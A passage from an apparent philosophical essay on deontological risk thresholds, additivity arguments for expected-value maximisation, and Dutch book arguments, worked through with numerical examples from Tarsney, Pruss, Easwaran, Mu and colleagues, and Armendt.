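| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who is 10.1% likely to be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building holding 500 people, who are 10% likely to be all non-combatants and otherwise all combatants | 10% | 50 |
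| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants | 10% | 1,000,000 |

With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city. The rule permits an act certain to kill a million people because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Changing the limit doesn't help, since one can adjust the number of cities and the brother's chance of innocence to match. This objection counts against any rule based only on the greatest risk to an individual, regardless of how many people bear it, and it doesn't involve doing two things together.

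### Tarsney's threshold

A limit of 10% needs some justification for not being 9% or 11%. Tarsney argues that in simple cases a deontologist can derive a threshold without picking a number. He uses *stochastic dominance*: one option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails stochastically dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The heads ticket does better when the coin lands heads, but the tails ticket has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2. There seems to be no reason to choose the heads ticket.

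Now suppose Tarsney has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise counts as better than any amount of fun, and breaking one as worse than any amount of boredom. If the chance that he promised is exactly 50%, the options compare as follows:

| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | 5 | 20 | Keeping a promise |
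|---|---|---|---|
| Helping Petunia | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Going to the game | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Helping is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, so it dominates. If the chance that he promised is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20, while helping has only a 49% chance, so neither option dominates. The threshold is therefore 50%.

The derivation depends on counting a kept promise as better than any pleasure. If keeping the promise merely avoided a wrong, and was worth 5 like any other afternoon of painting, helping would not dominate as long as there was any chance that he hadn't promised. The threshold is also very lax, since a judge should surely worry about a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent. Tarsney replies that avoiding dominated options is only a minimum requirement, and that deontologists may add stricter rules for graver wrongs.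 But they would then have to justify the stricter numbers, which was the original difficulty.

The 50% threshold still fails to agglomerate. If each skier is 40% likely to be oblivious, the marksman may shoot either, but the chance that at least one is oblivious is 64%, which is above the threshold. Tarsney replies that deontologists should judge each simple choice separately. On this view, the marksman has two choices, whether to kill one skier and whether to kill the other, even if he carries out both with one bullet. But if the only available shot would hit both skiers, he has one choice, with a 64% risk of killing someone oblivious, and he must let twenty people die. So he may kill both with a single bullet only if he could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney calls extremely counterintuitive.

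He accepts it because he thinks every absolutist has to accept something as odd, and his argument for this is stronger than the skier case. Suppose an agent may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then presumably:

1. A thousand agents may each do so, with different people at risk, although it is then 99.996% likely that at least one innocent person will die.
2. One agent may do it a thousand times over her life.
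3. She may do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
4. She may use a master button that does the same as all the others.
5. She may press the master button when there are no others, so that she has only one choice to make.
6. She may press it when the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
7. She may press it when she knows their names.

By the last step, she is knowingly killing ten innocent people to save ten thousand, which absolutism forbids. Tarsney would stop at step 5, where a thousand choices become one. Stopping at step 2 would mean an agent can reach a lifetime limit on moral risk, and stopping at step 7 would mean that she may kill people as long as she avoids learning who they are.

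### Keeping the priority and dropping the limit

Lee-Stronach defends theories on which some considerations have *lexical priority*, meaning that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh them. He represents this by giving each outcome two scores, one for the higher consideration and one for the lower. The agent maximises the expected higher score and uses the lower one only to break ties. If a death were instead given infinite disvalue, every option with any chance of causing a death would have the same expected value, minus infinity, and a reckless option would rank no lower than a careful one.

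In his example, an official is deciding whether to raise a speed limit. Pedestrians have a 5% chance of being careless. If they are, raising the limit scores −1,000 for safety and keeping it scores −2. The expected safety scores are −50 and −0.1, so she should keep the limit, however much passengers enjoy speed. This rule ranks packages, so it satisfies the conditional form. But it is nearly as strict as zero tolerance. Our judge could never convict anyone under it, because acquittal carries no risk of punishing the innocent.

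To soften the rule, Lee-Stronach has the agent ignore possibilities that are far less likely than the likeliest one. The cut-off depends on the context: it should be whichever one would best serve the agent's moral aims if she followed it as a policy. This reintroduces a threshold, and the agglomeration problem returns in a new form. Suppose the judge ignores any possibility less than a ninth as likely as the likeliest. She could describe her two defendants in either of these ways:

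| Description | Possibilities | What she ignores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| By defendant | Both guilty 88.4%, only A innocent 5.6%, only B innocent 5.6%, both innocent 0.4% | Everything but "both guilty" | Convict both |
| By whether anyone is innocent | Both guilty 88.4%, at least one innocent 11.6% | Nothing | Convict neither |

Lee-Stronach answers that a moral theory must specify whether it is concerned with the risk to identified people or the risk that anyone at all will suffer. The judge then has only one set of possibilities, and her verdicts are consistent. That seems right, but it doesn't end the dispute. Huemer's soldier case still challenges theories based on the risk to identified people, and his million trials challenge those based on the risk that there will be any victim.

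Ordinary expected utility can also accommodate an absolute prohibition if the value of saving lives has a ceiling. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving any number of lives is worth less than 100 and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never right, but an act with a less than 10% risk of doing so can be right if it saves enough lives. So even a successful argument for expected utility would not refute absolutism.

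However, the ceiling has a consequence that few absolutists would want. Suppose saving ten people is worth 50 and saving twenty is worth 75, and each skier is 4% likely to be oblivious. Shooting one skier then has an expected utility of 50 − 40 = 10, and shooting both has 75 − 80 = −5. The marksman should therefore shoot one and leave the other ten people to die, only because he has already saved ten. This doesn't violate the conditional form, since the second shot is wrong once he has fired the first.

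### Martin Smith's negligible risks

Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, keeps Lee-Stronach's ordered scores but changes the account of which risks an agent may ignore. He shows that if agents may ignore any outcome below a fixed probability, what they may do depends on how the outcomes are divided. A man has a pile of 10 million pills. Ten are deadly, the rest cure headaches, and his friend has a headache. If he may ignore anything less likely than one in 5 million, he must not hand over a pill at random, since it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing. But if he treats each deadly pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million, so he may ignore all ten. If he treats every harmless pill as a separate outcome too, he may ignore everything that could happen, and has nothing left from which to calculate an expected value. Lee-Stronach's comparison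 with the most likely possibility prevents him from ignoring every outcome, but whether he may hand over a pill can still depend on how the outcomes are described.

On Smith's account, a risk is negligible if the outcome would be sufficiently *abnormal*, meaning that it would call for a special explanation. If a sober driver in a sound car has a fatal crash on a short trip to the pharmacy, there must be some special explanation, such as brake failure or somebody running into the road. If someone picks a pill at random from a pile and gets the deadly one, no special explanation is needed, however large the pile. So a person may drive to the pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend, but may not give the friend a random pill from the pile, even if the pill is less likely to kill than the drive.

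Abnormality combines differently from probability. To explain why "X or Y" happened, it is enough to explain whichever is easier to explain, so "X or Y" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. If a death from act A and a death from act B are each negligible, then a death from one or the other is also negligible, provided neither act makes the other's harm more normal. Under that condition, any number of negligible risks combine into a negligible risk, whereas under a probability threshold they can add up to one that the agent must count.

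But the same feature causes trouble in Huemer's court example. Suppose that in each trial the defendant's innocence would call for a special explanation, such as a planted fingerprint. Then the possibility that at least one of a million trials punishes an innocent person is also negligible, though this is almost certain to happen. Smith concedes that his model can class a highly probable outcome as negligible and finds this troubling. He suggests a stricter limit when the stakes are high. But that would help in the court example only by making the risk in some single trial count as well, and then the ordered scores would forbid that conviction.

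### What the argument excludes

Huemer's own proposal is to give up infinite weights. If certainly doing wrong would give an agent a reason of weight W against an act, then a probability p of doing wrong gives her a reason of weight p × W. Say that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as convicting a guilty one is good. Each conviction at a 6% risk is then worth 0.94 − 0.06 × 10 = 0.34, and convicting both defendants is worth 0.68. Here are the verdicts of several rules on the two defendants:

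| Rule | Convict A alone | Convict B as well | Conditional form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% limit on each act, and on the pair | Allowed | Each act allowed, pair forbidden | Violated |
| 10% limit on total risk | Allowed | Forbidden | Obeyed |
| 10% limit on the risk to each person | Allowed | Allowed | Obeyed here, but not when both risks fall on one person |
| Ordered scores, ignoring no risks | Forbidden | Forbidden | Obeyed |
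| Weighing by probability | Allowed | Allowed | Obeyed |

The conditional form of the principle rules out testing each act separately against a limit and then applying the same limit to the combination. It doesn't favour weighing by probability over a limit on total risk, or even over a rule that would never convict anyone. Huemer doesn't claim that it does, and offers weighing as a natural way to handle risk for someone who has already given up absolute priorities.

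Lee-Stronach's further argument against fixed limits needs only one act. Suppose a theory forbids any treatment that is too likely to kill the patient, whatever the alternatives. A doctor can give her patient either a drug that exceeds the limit but might cure him or a drug that is certain to kill him. The theory forbids the only drug that could save him. This argument also counts against a limit on total risk, even though such a limit obeys the conditional form. It doesn't count against rules that compare the available options, including Lee-Stronach's ordered scores.

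The best case for weighing by probability comes from Huemer's reply about millions of trials. If weights simply add up, each further conviction at a 6% risk is worth 0.34 whatever the courts have done before, so jurors don't need to know how many other people have gone to prison. But requiring weights to add up is a much stronger demand than the conditional form, and other rules meet it too. For example, a court could count 100p² against each conviction instead of the 10p used in weighing. Both rules count 1 at a risk of 10%, but they give different results for two suspects who are each 5% likely to be innocent but can't both be. Convicting both carries a 10% chance of punishing exactly one innocent person, the same as convicting a single suspect at 10%. Weighing again counts 1 against this, while the squared rule counts only 0.5. Rejecting the squared rule for that reason requires assuming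 that a risk matters equally however it is divided among acts and people, and the conditional form gives no reason to assume this.

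## Deriving expected value maximisation from additivity

Additivity of preference is a much stronger requirement than the conditional form. Nora and Omar both maximise expected utility, yet Nora violates additivity, and so does Omar when one toss settles both his bets. Someone who never violates it has almost no freedom in her attitude to risk, and given a few weaker assumptions, she must rank gambles by expected value.

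### Pruss's theorem

In *An argument for expected utility maximization*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2014) proposes six axioms about gambles with known probabilities, whose payoffs are real numbers between an upper and a lower limit.

- Transitivity: if the agent prefers B to A and C to B, she prefers C to A.
- Domination: if B pays at least as much as A in every state, she prefers B to everything she prefers A to, and anything she prefers to B she also prefers to A.
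- Sure thing: she prefers a larger certain payoff to a smaller one.
- Additivity: if she prefers C to A and D to B, she prefers C + D to A + B.
- Equivalence: if two gambles give the same chance of every payoff, they are interchangeable in her preferences.
- Continuity: there are events of every probability between 0 and 1, each contained in the more probable ones.

The last axiom is about the world, not her preferences, and shares only its name with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. Any irrelevant random process, such as radioactive decay, will supply the events it requires. By the theorem, whenever two gambles differ in expected value, she prefers the one with the higher value.

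A commenter on the post, IanS, explains the idea with a choice between an even chance of $2 and a sure $1. An agent with two tickets that each pay $1 if a coin lands heads has an even chance of $2. If the agent swaps one of them for a ticket that pays $1 if the same coin lands tails, the new pair pays $1 for certain. By Equivalence, the tails ticket is as good as the heads ticket. If combining tickets can't change their value, the two pairs are also equally good, so the agent should be indifferent between the even chance of $2 and the sure $1.

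The same trick works for any number of equally likely states. Suppose a gamble pays $9, $3 or $0, each with a probability of one third, so that its expected value is $4. Shifting the payoffs round by one state, and then by two, produces two more gambles with the same chances:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gamble | $9 | $3 | $0 |
| Shifted by one | $0 | $9 | $3 |
| Shifted by two | $3 | $0 | $9 |
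| All three together | $12 | $12 | $12 |

If the agent preferred a sure $3.50 to the original gamble, then by Equivalence she would also prefer $3.50 to each of the shifted gambles, and by Additivity she would prefer a sure $10.50 to a sure $12. The same argument applies to any sure sum below $4, so she never prefers such a sum to the gamble. By the reverse argument, she never prefers the gamble to a sure sum above $4.

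If her preferences are complete, she must prefer the gamble to $3.50 or be indifferent between them. She can't be indifferent, because then she would prefer $3.60 to the gamble, which we have just ruled out. This step assumes that indifference is transitive. She therefore prefers the gamble to every sure sum below $4, and prefers every sure sum above $4 to the gamble. Now suppose another gamble has an expected value of $5. She prefers it to a sure $4.50, and prefers the $4.50 to the first gamble, so by Transitivity she prefers the second gamble to the first.

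A gamble over n equally likely states has n shifted versions, and in every state their payoffs add up to n times the gamble's mean. Domination and Continuity extend the result to all other bounded gambles, since one can squeeze each of them between two gambles over equally likely states.

### Whether the theorem needs completeness

Pruss does not list completeness as an axiom, but with Additivity worded as it is above, the theorem fails without it. Suppose an agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the worst payoff of the first is higher than the best payoff of the second, ignoring payoffs with zero probability. She satisfies all six axioms. Additivity holds because if C always pays more than A could, and D always pays more than B could, then C + D always pays more than A + B could. Yet she has no preference between a sure $1 and an even chance of $1 million.

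A stronger additivity axiom makes completeness unnecessary. Suppose that adding *the same* gamble to both options never changes a preference. Writing the payoff on heads first and the payoff on tails second, we can then derive a preference for an even chance of $2.20 over a sure $1:

1. The agent prefers ($0.10, $0.10) to ($0, $0), by Sure thing.
2. Add ($0, $1.10) to both. She prefers ($0.10, $1.20) to ($0, $1.10).
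3. Swap heads and tails in the first gamble. By Equivalence, she prefers ($1.20, $0.10) to ($0, $1.10).
4. Add ($1, −$0.10) to both. She prefers ($2.20, $0) to ($1, $1).

Pruss later suggested replacing Additivity with the axiom that if the agent prefers C to A, and D pays more than B by at least some fixed amount in every state, then she must prefer C + D to A + B. The derivation also works from this axiom, with slightly different numbers. An argument that allows for incomplete preferences therefore has to assume one of these stronger axioms, and its conclusion then rules out incompleteness except possibly between gambles with equal expected values.

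Easwaran (2014) reaches a similar result more directly in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. A *representation theorem*, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, starts from an agent's preferences and derives numbers that describe them. Easwaran thinks this gets the explanation backwards, since we ordinarily think people should prefer an act because of how likely and how valuable its outcomes are. He therefore starts with probabilities and values and makes two main assumptions about what an agent should prefer. She should prefer an act that turns out better in every state. She should also be indifferent to a *trade-off* that takes some amount of value from one set of states and adds the same amount to an equally probable set.

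One of Easwaran's examples compares a coin flip for 3 units of utility or nothing with a guaranteed 1 unit. Moving 1.5 units from the winning side to the losing side turns the coin flip into a guaranteed 1.5, which is better than 1. Easwaran proves that chains of such steps never lead to contradictory preferences. He also proves that they yield every strict preference that expected utility requires between bounded acts on the same set of states, as long as one can always split a possible event into less probable ones. The proof doesn't require the agent to be able to compare every pair of acts.

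Easwaran's method also ranks some acts whose expected utility is infinite. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ units if that takes n tosses. The game has infinite expected utility, and so does the game combined with a separate coin flip that wins 3 units or loses 1. The combination ranks higher under his trade-offs, because moving 1.5 units from the winning side of the extra flip to the losing side turns the flip into a gain of at least half a unit in every state.

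Pruss remarks that moving bits of utility between equally likely outcomes "is not very different from Additivity", and the four steps above support him, since their net effect is to move $1.10 from tails to heads. But Easwaran's version makes the controversial assumption easier to see. Someone who dislikes risk will say that gaining a unit where she would otherwise lose matters more than giving up a unit where she would win. Easwaran acknowledges that his trade-offs conflict with Buchak's theory for this reason, and he suspects that a modified trade-off rule could accommodate it. Peterson (2002), in *An argument for the principle of maximizing expected utility*, had earlier tried to do without the independence axiom by breaking expected utility maximisation into a sequence of simpler rules.

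### De Finetti's theorem

Pruss and Easwaran take probabilities as given, but Bruno de Finetti showed in 1931 that probabilities can be derived from additivity too. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, restate his result as a theorem about one person's preferences at one time. They define a *book* as a set of preferences that add up to a sure loss. The agent finds each of several gambles at least as good as some alternative, but the chosen gambles together pay less than the alternatives together, whatever happens.

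Suppose there are finitely many states, the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and every gamble has a *fair price*, a sure sum that she finds exactly as good. Diecidue and Wakker prove that the following three conditions are equivalent:

- No book exists among her preferences.
- She prefers a gamble that pays more in every state, and adding the same gamble to both options never reverses a preference.
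- There are probabilities for the states such that she ranks gambles by expected value.

The proof first shows that her prices must satisfy the package principle. Suppose she values one gamble at $3 and another at $4, but the pair at only $6. Then she finds the first gamble at least as good as $3, the second at least as good as $4, and $6 at least as good as the pair. Her choices in these three comparisons give her both gambles and $6, while the alternatives would give her both gambles and $7. These choices form a book because they leave her $1 worse off however the gambles turn out. If she valued the pair at more than $7, the opposite choices would form a book.

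Any gamble is a bundle of tickets that each pay $1 in a single state, so its price is the sum of each ticket's price multiplied by its quantity. No ticket can have a negative price. One ticket for every state together pay $1 for certain, so their prices add up to 1. The ticket prices therefore behave like probabilities, and the price of a gamble is its expected value under those probabilities.

Philosophers more often use this theorem to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. As a derivation of expected value, it has the same strengths and weaknesses as Pruss's. Diecidue and Wakker think that the derivation depends mostly on additivity.

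### Money or utility

The axioms refer only to numbers, and it matters what the numbers measure. If they are dollars, then C + D is what an agent gets by taking both C and D, as agglomeration requires. But the axioms then imply that she should be indifferent to risk with money. Nora would have to take both bets and risk the rent, and nobody could rationally pay more for fire insurance than the average loss it covers. Diecidue and Wakker defend additivity only for moderate stakes, arguing that winning or losing a little money hardly changes a person's needs.

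Pruss measures payoffs in utilities. The theorem then yields the conclusion he wants, but adding utilities no longer corresponds to taking both gambles. Nora's utility for winning $150 is 120. Adding two such wins gives 240, but winning both bets would bring her $300, which has a utility of only 200. So "C + D" in the axiom is a more lucrative gamble that nobody has offered her. The idea that two good choices should make a good combination doesn't support an axiom about that gamble.

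The derivation also needs a way to find the utilities. If they come from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the agent already maximises expected utility, so additivity is not needed to prove this and can only add a restriction. As IanS observes, someone who accepts that theorem and also requires additivity over payoffs should conclude that utility is proportional to the payoffs.

A defender of additivity needs a scale of value that does not depend on attitudes to risk. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*. They start from preferences among outcomes that involve no uncertainty, and look for cases where the outcomes of two activities are *separable*, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect how the person ranks the outcomes of the other. They then assign numbers so that the value of the combined outcome is the sum of the separate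 values. This scale is unique apart from the choice of unit. Easwaran instead assumes that some outcomes differ in value by definite amounts. He leaves open what makes this so, and admits that the answer may lead back to representation theorems.

On a separable scale, C + D is the result of taking both gambles, and the argument is not circular. This seems to me the best setting for additivity, if the reader grants that such a scale exists.

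Even there, the conclusion is that the agent must be indifferent to risk in whatever the scale measures, and the way the scale was built does not imply that she should be.

### Why Pruss withdrew his defence

Pruss first defended additivity by arguing that if C is the right choice over A and D is the right choice over B, then C and D together must be the right choice over A and B together. In the comments he withdrew this argument and credited Lara Buchak with showing him the mistake. He had been imagining two choices in a row, first between A and C and then between B and D. But if the agent knows that she will choose D whatever she does now, her first choice is really between A + D and C + D. Someone who is sensitive to risk, or whose utility is not proportional to the payoffs, can prefer C to A and still prefer A + D to C + D.

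Nora, for example, would take the coin bet if it were the only one on offer, but not if she were sure to take the die bet. One could repair the argument by assuming that she prefers A + D to A + B, and C + D to A + D. It then follows from transitivity alone that she prefers C + D to A + B. The repaired argument is a version of the conditional form, which every rule that ranks whole packages satisfies.

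The objection applies even if payoffs are in the right units, because additivity ignores correlations between gambles. In IanS's example, an adventurous person may prefer the two heads tickets because they win together, while a cautious person may prefer one ticket of each kind because one pays whenever the other doesn't. Both preferences violate additivity. Diecidue and Wakker discuss a similar case of *hedging*, where one gamble offsets the risk of another. A cautious person might prefer a sure $9 to a ticket that pays $20 on heads, and also to one that pays $20 on tails. By additivity, she must then prefer $18 to the two tickets together, which pay $20 for certain. Yet her original preferences seem reasonable, since each ticket is risky only without the other.

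Additivity also rules out some preferences that do look foolish. A roulette wheel has 37 numbers, and a $1 bet on one of them makes a profit of $35 if it wins. A gambler may prefer a bet on any single number to not betting, but betting $1 on every number would lose him $1 for certain. Diecidue and Wakker suggest that he is paying for hope, since the first bet makes a win possible and later bets only make it more likely. They regard the gambler as irrational, but additivity rules out the cautious ticket holder's preferences as well as his, so violating it does not by itself show that someone has made a mistake.

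Pruss still thinks preferences should not depend on background gambles in this way, and he offers another argument. Suppose that adding a fixed sum to both options never changes a preference, and that an agent prefers B to A but does not prefer B + C to A + C. She is about to learn what C pays. Whatever it pays, C will then be a fixed sum, so she will prefer B + C to A + C. It seems odd that she doesn't prefer it already, and odder still that she would lose the preference if she forgot the amount.

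This argument works only if C is independent of A and B. Let A be the $20 heads ticket, B a sure $9, and C the $20 tails ticket. If the agent learns that C pays nothing, she also learns that the coin landed heads. A is then worth $20, so she no longer prefers B.

### Adding only gambles that cannot hedge each other

Diecidue and Wakker keep additivity but restrict it to *comonotonic* gambles. Two gambles are comonotonic if no change of state raises the payoff of one and lowers the payoff of the other, so neither can hedge the other. With this restriction, de Finetti's theorem leads to *rank-dependent* rules instead of expected value. In these rules, the weight of a state depends on how its payoff ranks among the gamble's other payoffs.

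These rules use a function W that gives each event a number from 0 to 1, where adding states to an event never lowers its number. The state with the best payoff is weighted by its W value. Each further state, from better to worse, is weighted by the increase in W from adding it to the better states. Suppose W is 0.4 for heads and 0.4 for tails. A ticket that pays $20 on heads is then worth 0.4 × $20 + 0.6 × $0 = $8, and so is a ticket that pays $20 on tails, but the pair is worth $20 because it pays $20 either way. A second heads ticket would add exactly $8 to the first, because it doesn't hedge it.

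Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility has this form when payoffs are in utilities and W is each event's adjusted probability. Someone who thinks hedging is a good reason to value two gambles together more than separately can therefore accept restricted additivity and still reject expected utility. Diecidue and Wakker consider rank-dependent rules more useful for describing people's choices than for judging them, but their theorem does not depend on that opinion.

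### Adding only independent gambles

IanS suggested a different restriction, to statistically independent gambles. Pruss noticed that maximin satisfies the restricted principle, as does *maximax*, the rule of ranking gambles by their best possible payoff. If two gambles are independent, their best payoffs can occur together, so the best payoff of the pair is the sum of the two. The same is true of the worst payoffs. IanS added that ranking gambles by their mean payoff plus their maximum payoff also satisfies the principle.

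Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, found every rule of this kind. They consider rules that give each bounded gamble a value, where the value depends only on the chances of the payoffs and a sure sum is worth itself. The rule must never give a gamble a lower value than one it stochastically dominates, and the values of independent gambles must add up. The basic examples are

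K_a(X) = (1/a) × ln E[e^(aX)],

where E stands for expected value and a is any number other than zero. This is the sure sum that someone with constant absolute risk aversion finds exactly as good as X. Negative values of a describe people who avoid risk, and positive values describe people who seek it. As a approaches 0, K_a approaches the expected value. As a falls without limit, it approaches the worst payoff, and as a rises without limit, the best payoff. Mu and colleagues prove that every rule that meets their conditions is a weighted average of these values, including the three limits.

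Omar's bet, which wins $80 or loses $40 on a coin toss, shows how the rules behave:

| Rule | One bet | Two bets, separate tosses | Two bets that win on opposite sides of one toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst payoff | −$40 | −$80 | $40 |
| K_a with a = −0.01 | $2.99 | $5.97 | $40 |
| Expected value | $20 | $40 | $40 |
| K_a with a = 0.01 | $37.01 | $74.03 | $40 |
| Best payoff | $80 | $160 | $40 |
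| Average of expected value and best payoff | $50 | $100 | $40 |

When the two bets are on separate tosses, every rule assigns the pair twice the value of one bet, apart from rounding. When they are opposite bets on the same toss, the pair pays $40 for certain, which is twice the value of a single bet only under the expected value rule.

The proof depends on adding background noise. Mu and colleagues show that if K_a is higher for X than for Y at every a, including the limits, then there is an independent gamble Z such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z. For example, let X pay 1 with a probability of one third and otherwise nothing, and let Y be equally likely to pay any amount from −0.6 to 0.4. X does not dominate Y, because Y is more likely to pay more than 0.05. But if Z is an independent coin flip that gains or loses 0.2, X + Z is at least as likely as Y + Z to exceed any given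 amount. A rule that respects dominance and adds the values of independent gambles must then rank X at least as high as Y. So such a rule can depend only on the K_a values, and further mathematics shows that it must average them.

Most of these rules are not versions of expected utility. According to Sandomirskiy and colleagues, the only ones that are use a single K_a with a finite a, which includes expected value. Take a rule that gives equal weight to the worst payoff, the mean and the best payoff, and apply it to a version of Allais's problem:

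| Gamble | Chances | Value under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 for certain | $10 |
| B | 89% chance of $10, 10% chance of $11, 1% chance of nothing | $7 |
| C | 11% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | $3.70 |
| D | 10% chance of $11, otherwise nothing | $4.03 |

The rule ranks A above B and D above C, as many people do. No expected utility maximiser can have both preferences, because B differs from A in the same way that D differs from C. Additivity for independent gambles therefore cannot replace the independence axiom, despite the similar names.

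It does support a limited form of separate assessment. Mu and colleagues imagine a bank where a trader chooses between two contracts while an administrator chooses between two insurance policies for the building, and the two decisions involve independent risks. Suppose each employee always prefers a gamble with a little extra money added, and never reverses a preference because of a small enough change in payoffs. Then their combined choices are certain to avoid stochastically dominated results only if both follow the same rule from this family. The same holds for one person making the two decisions separately. This completes the result of Rabin and Weizsäcker, who had found that separate assessment can lead to dominated results but had not identified all the preferences that avoid them.

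### Getting back to expected value

How much an argument from additivity proves depends on which gambles it adds:

| Gambles whose values must add up | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| All | Expected value |
| Comonotonic | Rank-dependent rules |
| Independent | Weighted averages of K_a |
| Both comonotonic and independent | Weighted averages of worst payoff, mean and best payoff |

The last row follows from a result of Sandomirskiy and colleagues. A gamble is comonotonic with itself, so doubling its payoffs must double its value. They show that among the averages of K_a, only those built from the worst payoff, the mean and the best payoff have this property. We can also exclude the worst and best payoffs by requiring that a tiny change in probability never causes a large jump in value. A one-in-a-billion chance of $1 million raises the best payoff from nothing to $1 million, so a rule that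 gives the best payoff any fixed weight would fail. Pruss did not want to require this because he was interested in Pascal's Wager, where a tiny chance of an infinite reward is supposed to matter enormously.

Widening the range of gambles has a similar effect. *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups* (2019)

 extends the analysis to gambles with no limit on their payoffs, provided that the expected value is finite. On that wider range, every rule that respects stochastic dominance and adds independent values is a multiple of expected value. The proof in that paper again adds background noise, but now the noise can include rare and enormous gains and losses. With enough of it, a gamble stochastically dominates any sure sum even slightly below its mean, once the same noise is added to both. A rule that respects dominance must therefore value the gamble at its mean.

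This apparent derivation of expected value, which doesn't add correlated gambles, also assumes that every gamble has a finite value. Every competing rule violates that assumption for gambles with such extreme payoffs. If losses are unbounded, the worst payoff is minus infinity, and K_a can be infinite too. A cautious person could reasonably reply that some of these gambles are worse than any sure loss, and so have no finite value. As Mu and colleagues point out, her rule is still well defined for bounded gambles, the only ones Pruss set out to rank.

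## When bets accepted one by one add up to a loss

Pruss lists additivity among his axioms, but arguments about betting often rely on an equally strong assumption without stating it. Their premises are that an agent would accept each of several bets when offered them one at a time, and that the bets together are certain to lose money. Their conclusion is that she is irrational. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

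### A Dutch book, step by step

Mira is following a horse race. Her credence, or degree of belief, is 0.4 that Arrow will win and 0.4 that Bolt will win. They can't both win, so by the laws of probability her credence that one of them will win should be 0.8, but it is 0.9. Suppose she is willing to buy or sell any ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, at a price in dollars equal to her credence in the claim. A bookie sells her an "Arrow or Bolt" ticket for 90 cents, then buys an Arrow ticket and a Bolt ticket from her for 40 cents each.

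| Mira's trade | Arrow wins | Bolt wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "Arrow or Bolt" for 90¢ | +10¢ | +10¢ | −90¢ |
| Sells Arrow for 40¢ | −60¢ | +40¢ | +40¢ |
| Sells Bolt for 40¢ | +40¢ | −60¢ | +40¢ |
| Total | −10¢ | −10¢ | −10¢ |

Whatever she wins on one ticket she must pay out on another, so she always loses the 10 cents by which her purchase exceeds her sales. If her credence in "Arrow or Bolt" were below 0.8, the bookie could reverse all three trades. The recipe works against any credences that break this law of probability, and philosophers use it to argue that such credences are irrational. The argument runs as follows:

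1. Mira finds it acceptable to buy "Arrow or Bolt" for 90 cents.
2. She finds it acceptable to sell an Arrow ticket for 40 cents.
3. She finds it acceptable to sell a Bolt ticket for 40 cents.
4. So she finds it acceptable to make all three trades.
5. The three trades together are certain to lose 10 cents.
6. Credences that make a certain loss acceptable are irrational.

Step 4 relies on the package principle without stating it. The earlier steps are about each trade on its own, and a conclusion about all three together follows only on the assumption that the values of trades add up. A reader can find this assumption in any betting argument by looking for the line where "each of these bets" becomes "all of these bets".

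The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that some philosophers avoid claiming that the agent would *accept* the bets. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach say that she regards each bet as fair, and David Christensen says that her beliefs sanction each bet as fair. But she may regard each bet as fair without regarding the whole set as fair, so the same gap remains despite the change in wording.

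Steps 1 to 3 also assume that a ticket's fair price is its payoff multiplied by her credence, which is the rule of expected value. Someone arguing only about credences can perhaps take that rule for granted, but doing so in an argument for expected value would be circular.

### Schick's objection and Armendt's reply

Frederic Schick objected to step 4 in a 1986 article, "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps". Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, sets out the objection and tries to answer it. He writes V for the value of a bet and divides what the argument needs into two equalities:

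V(Arrow) + V(Bolt) = V(Arrow and Bolt tickets together) = V("Arrow or Bolt")

The equality on the right is hard to deny. Since the horses can't both win, holding both tickets pays exactly what a single "Arrow or Bolt" ticket pays. Anyone who values them differently is giving the same thing two values because it is described in two ways. Armendt calls this *divided-mind inconsistency*, and he thinks it is the real flaw that a Dutch book reveals. The bookie's bets only illustrate the flaw, so it doesn't matter that Mira may never meet a bookie. Armendt finds this idea in Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 called it absurd for a choice to depend on how the options are presented.

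The equality on the left is the package principle, and consistency does not require it. Mira can value each horse's ticket at 40 cents and both tickets together at 90 cents, the same as the "Arrow or Bolt" ticket. She then gives each thing a single value and avoids the loss. After she sells the Arrow ticket for 40 cents, selling a Bolt ticket too would leave her owing $1 if either horse wins. She values that debt at 90 cents, so she asks another 50 cents for the Bolt ticket. The 90 cents she collects is exactly the price of the "Arrow or Bolt" ticket.

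Mira's credences may still be irrational. Schick's point is only that the bookie hasn't shown it.

Armendt grants that goods may not be worth the sum of their separate values when combined. He imagines having $2 when the bus costs $1 and a cab costs $6. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six, or make the same bet on five, but he would not make both bets, because losing both would mean walking home. Dollars don't measure everything that matters here, so Armendt suggests stating the payoffs in units of value that include the cab ride and the walk.

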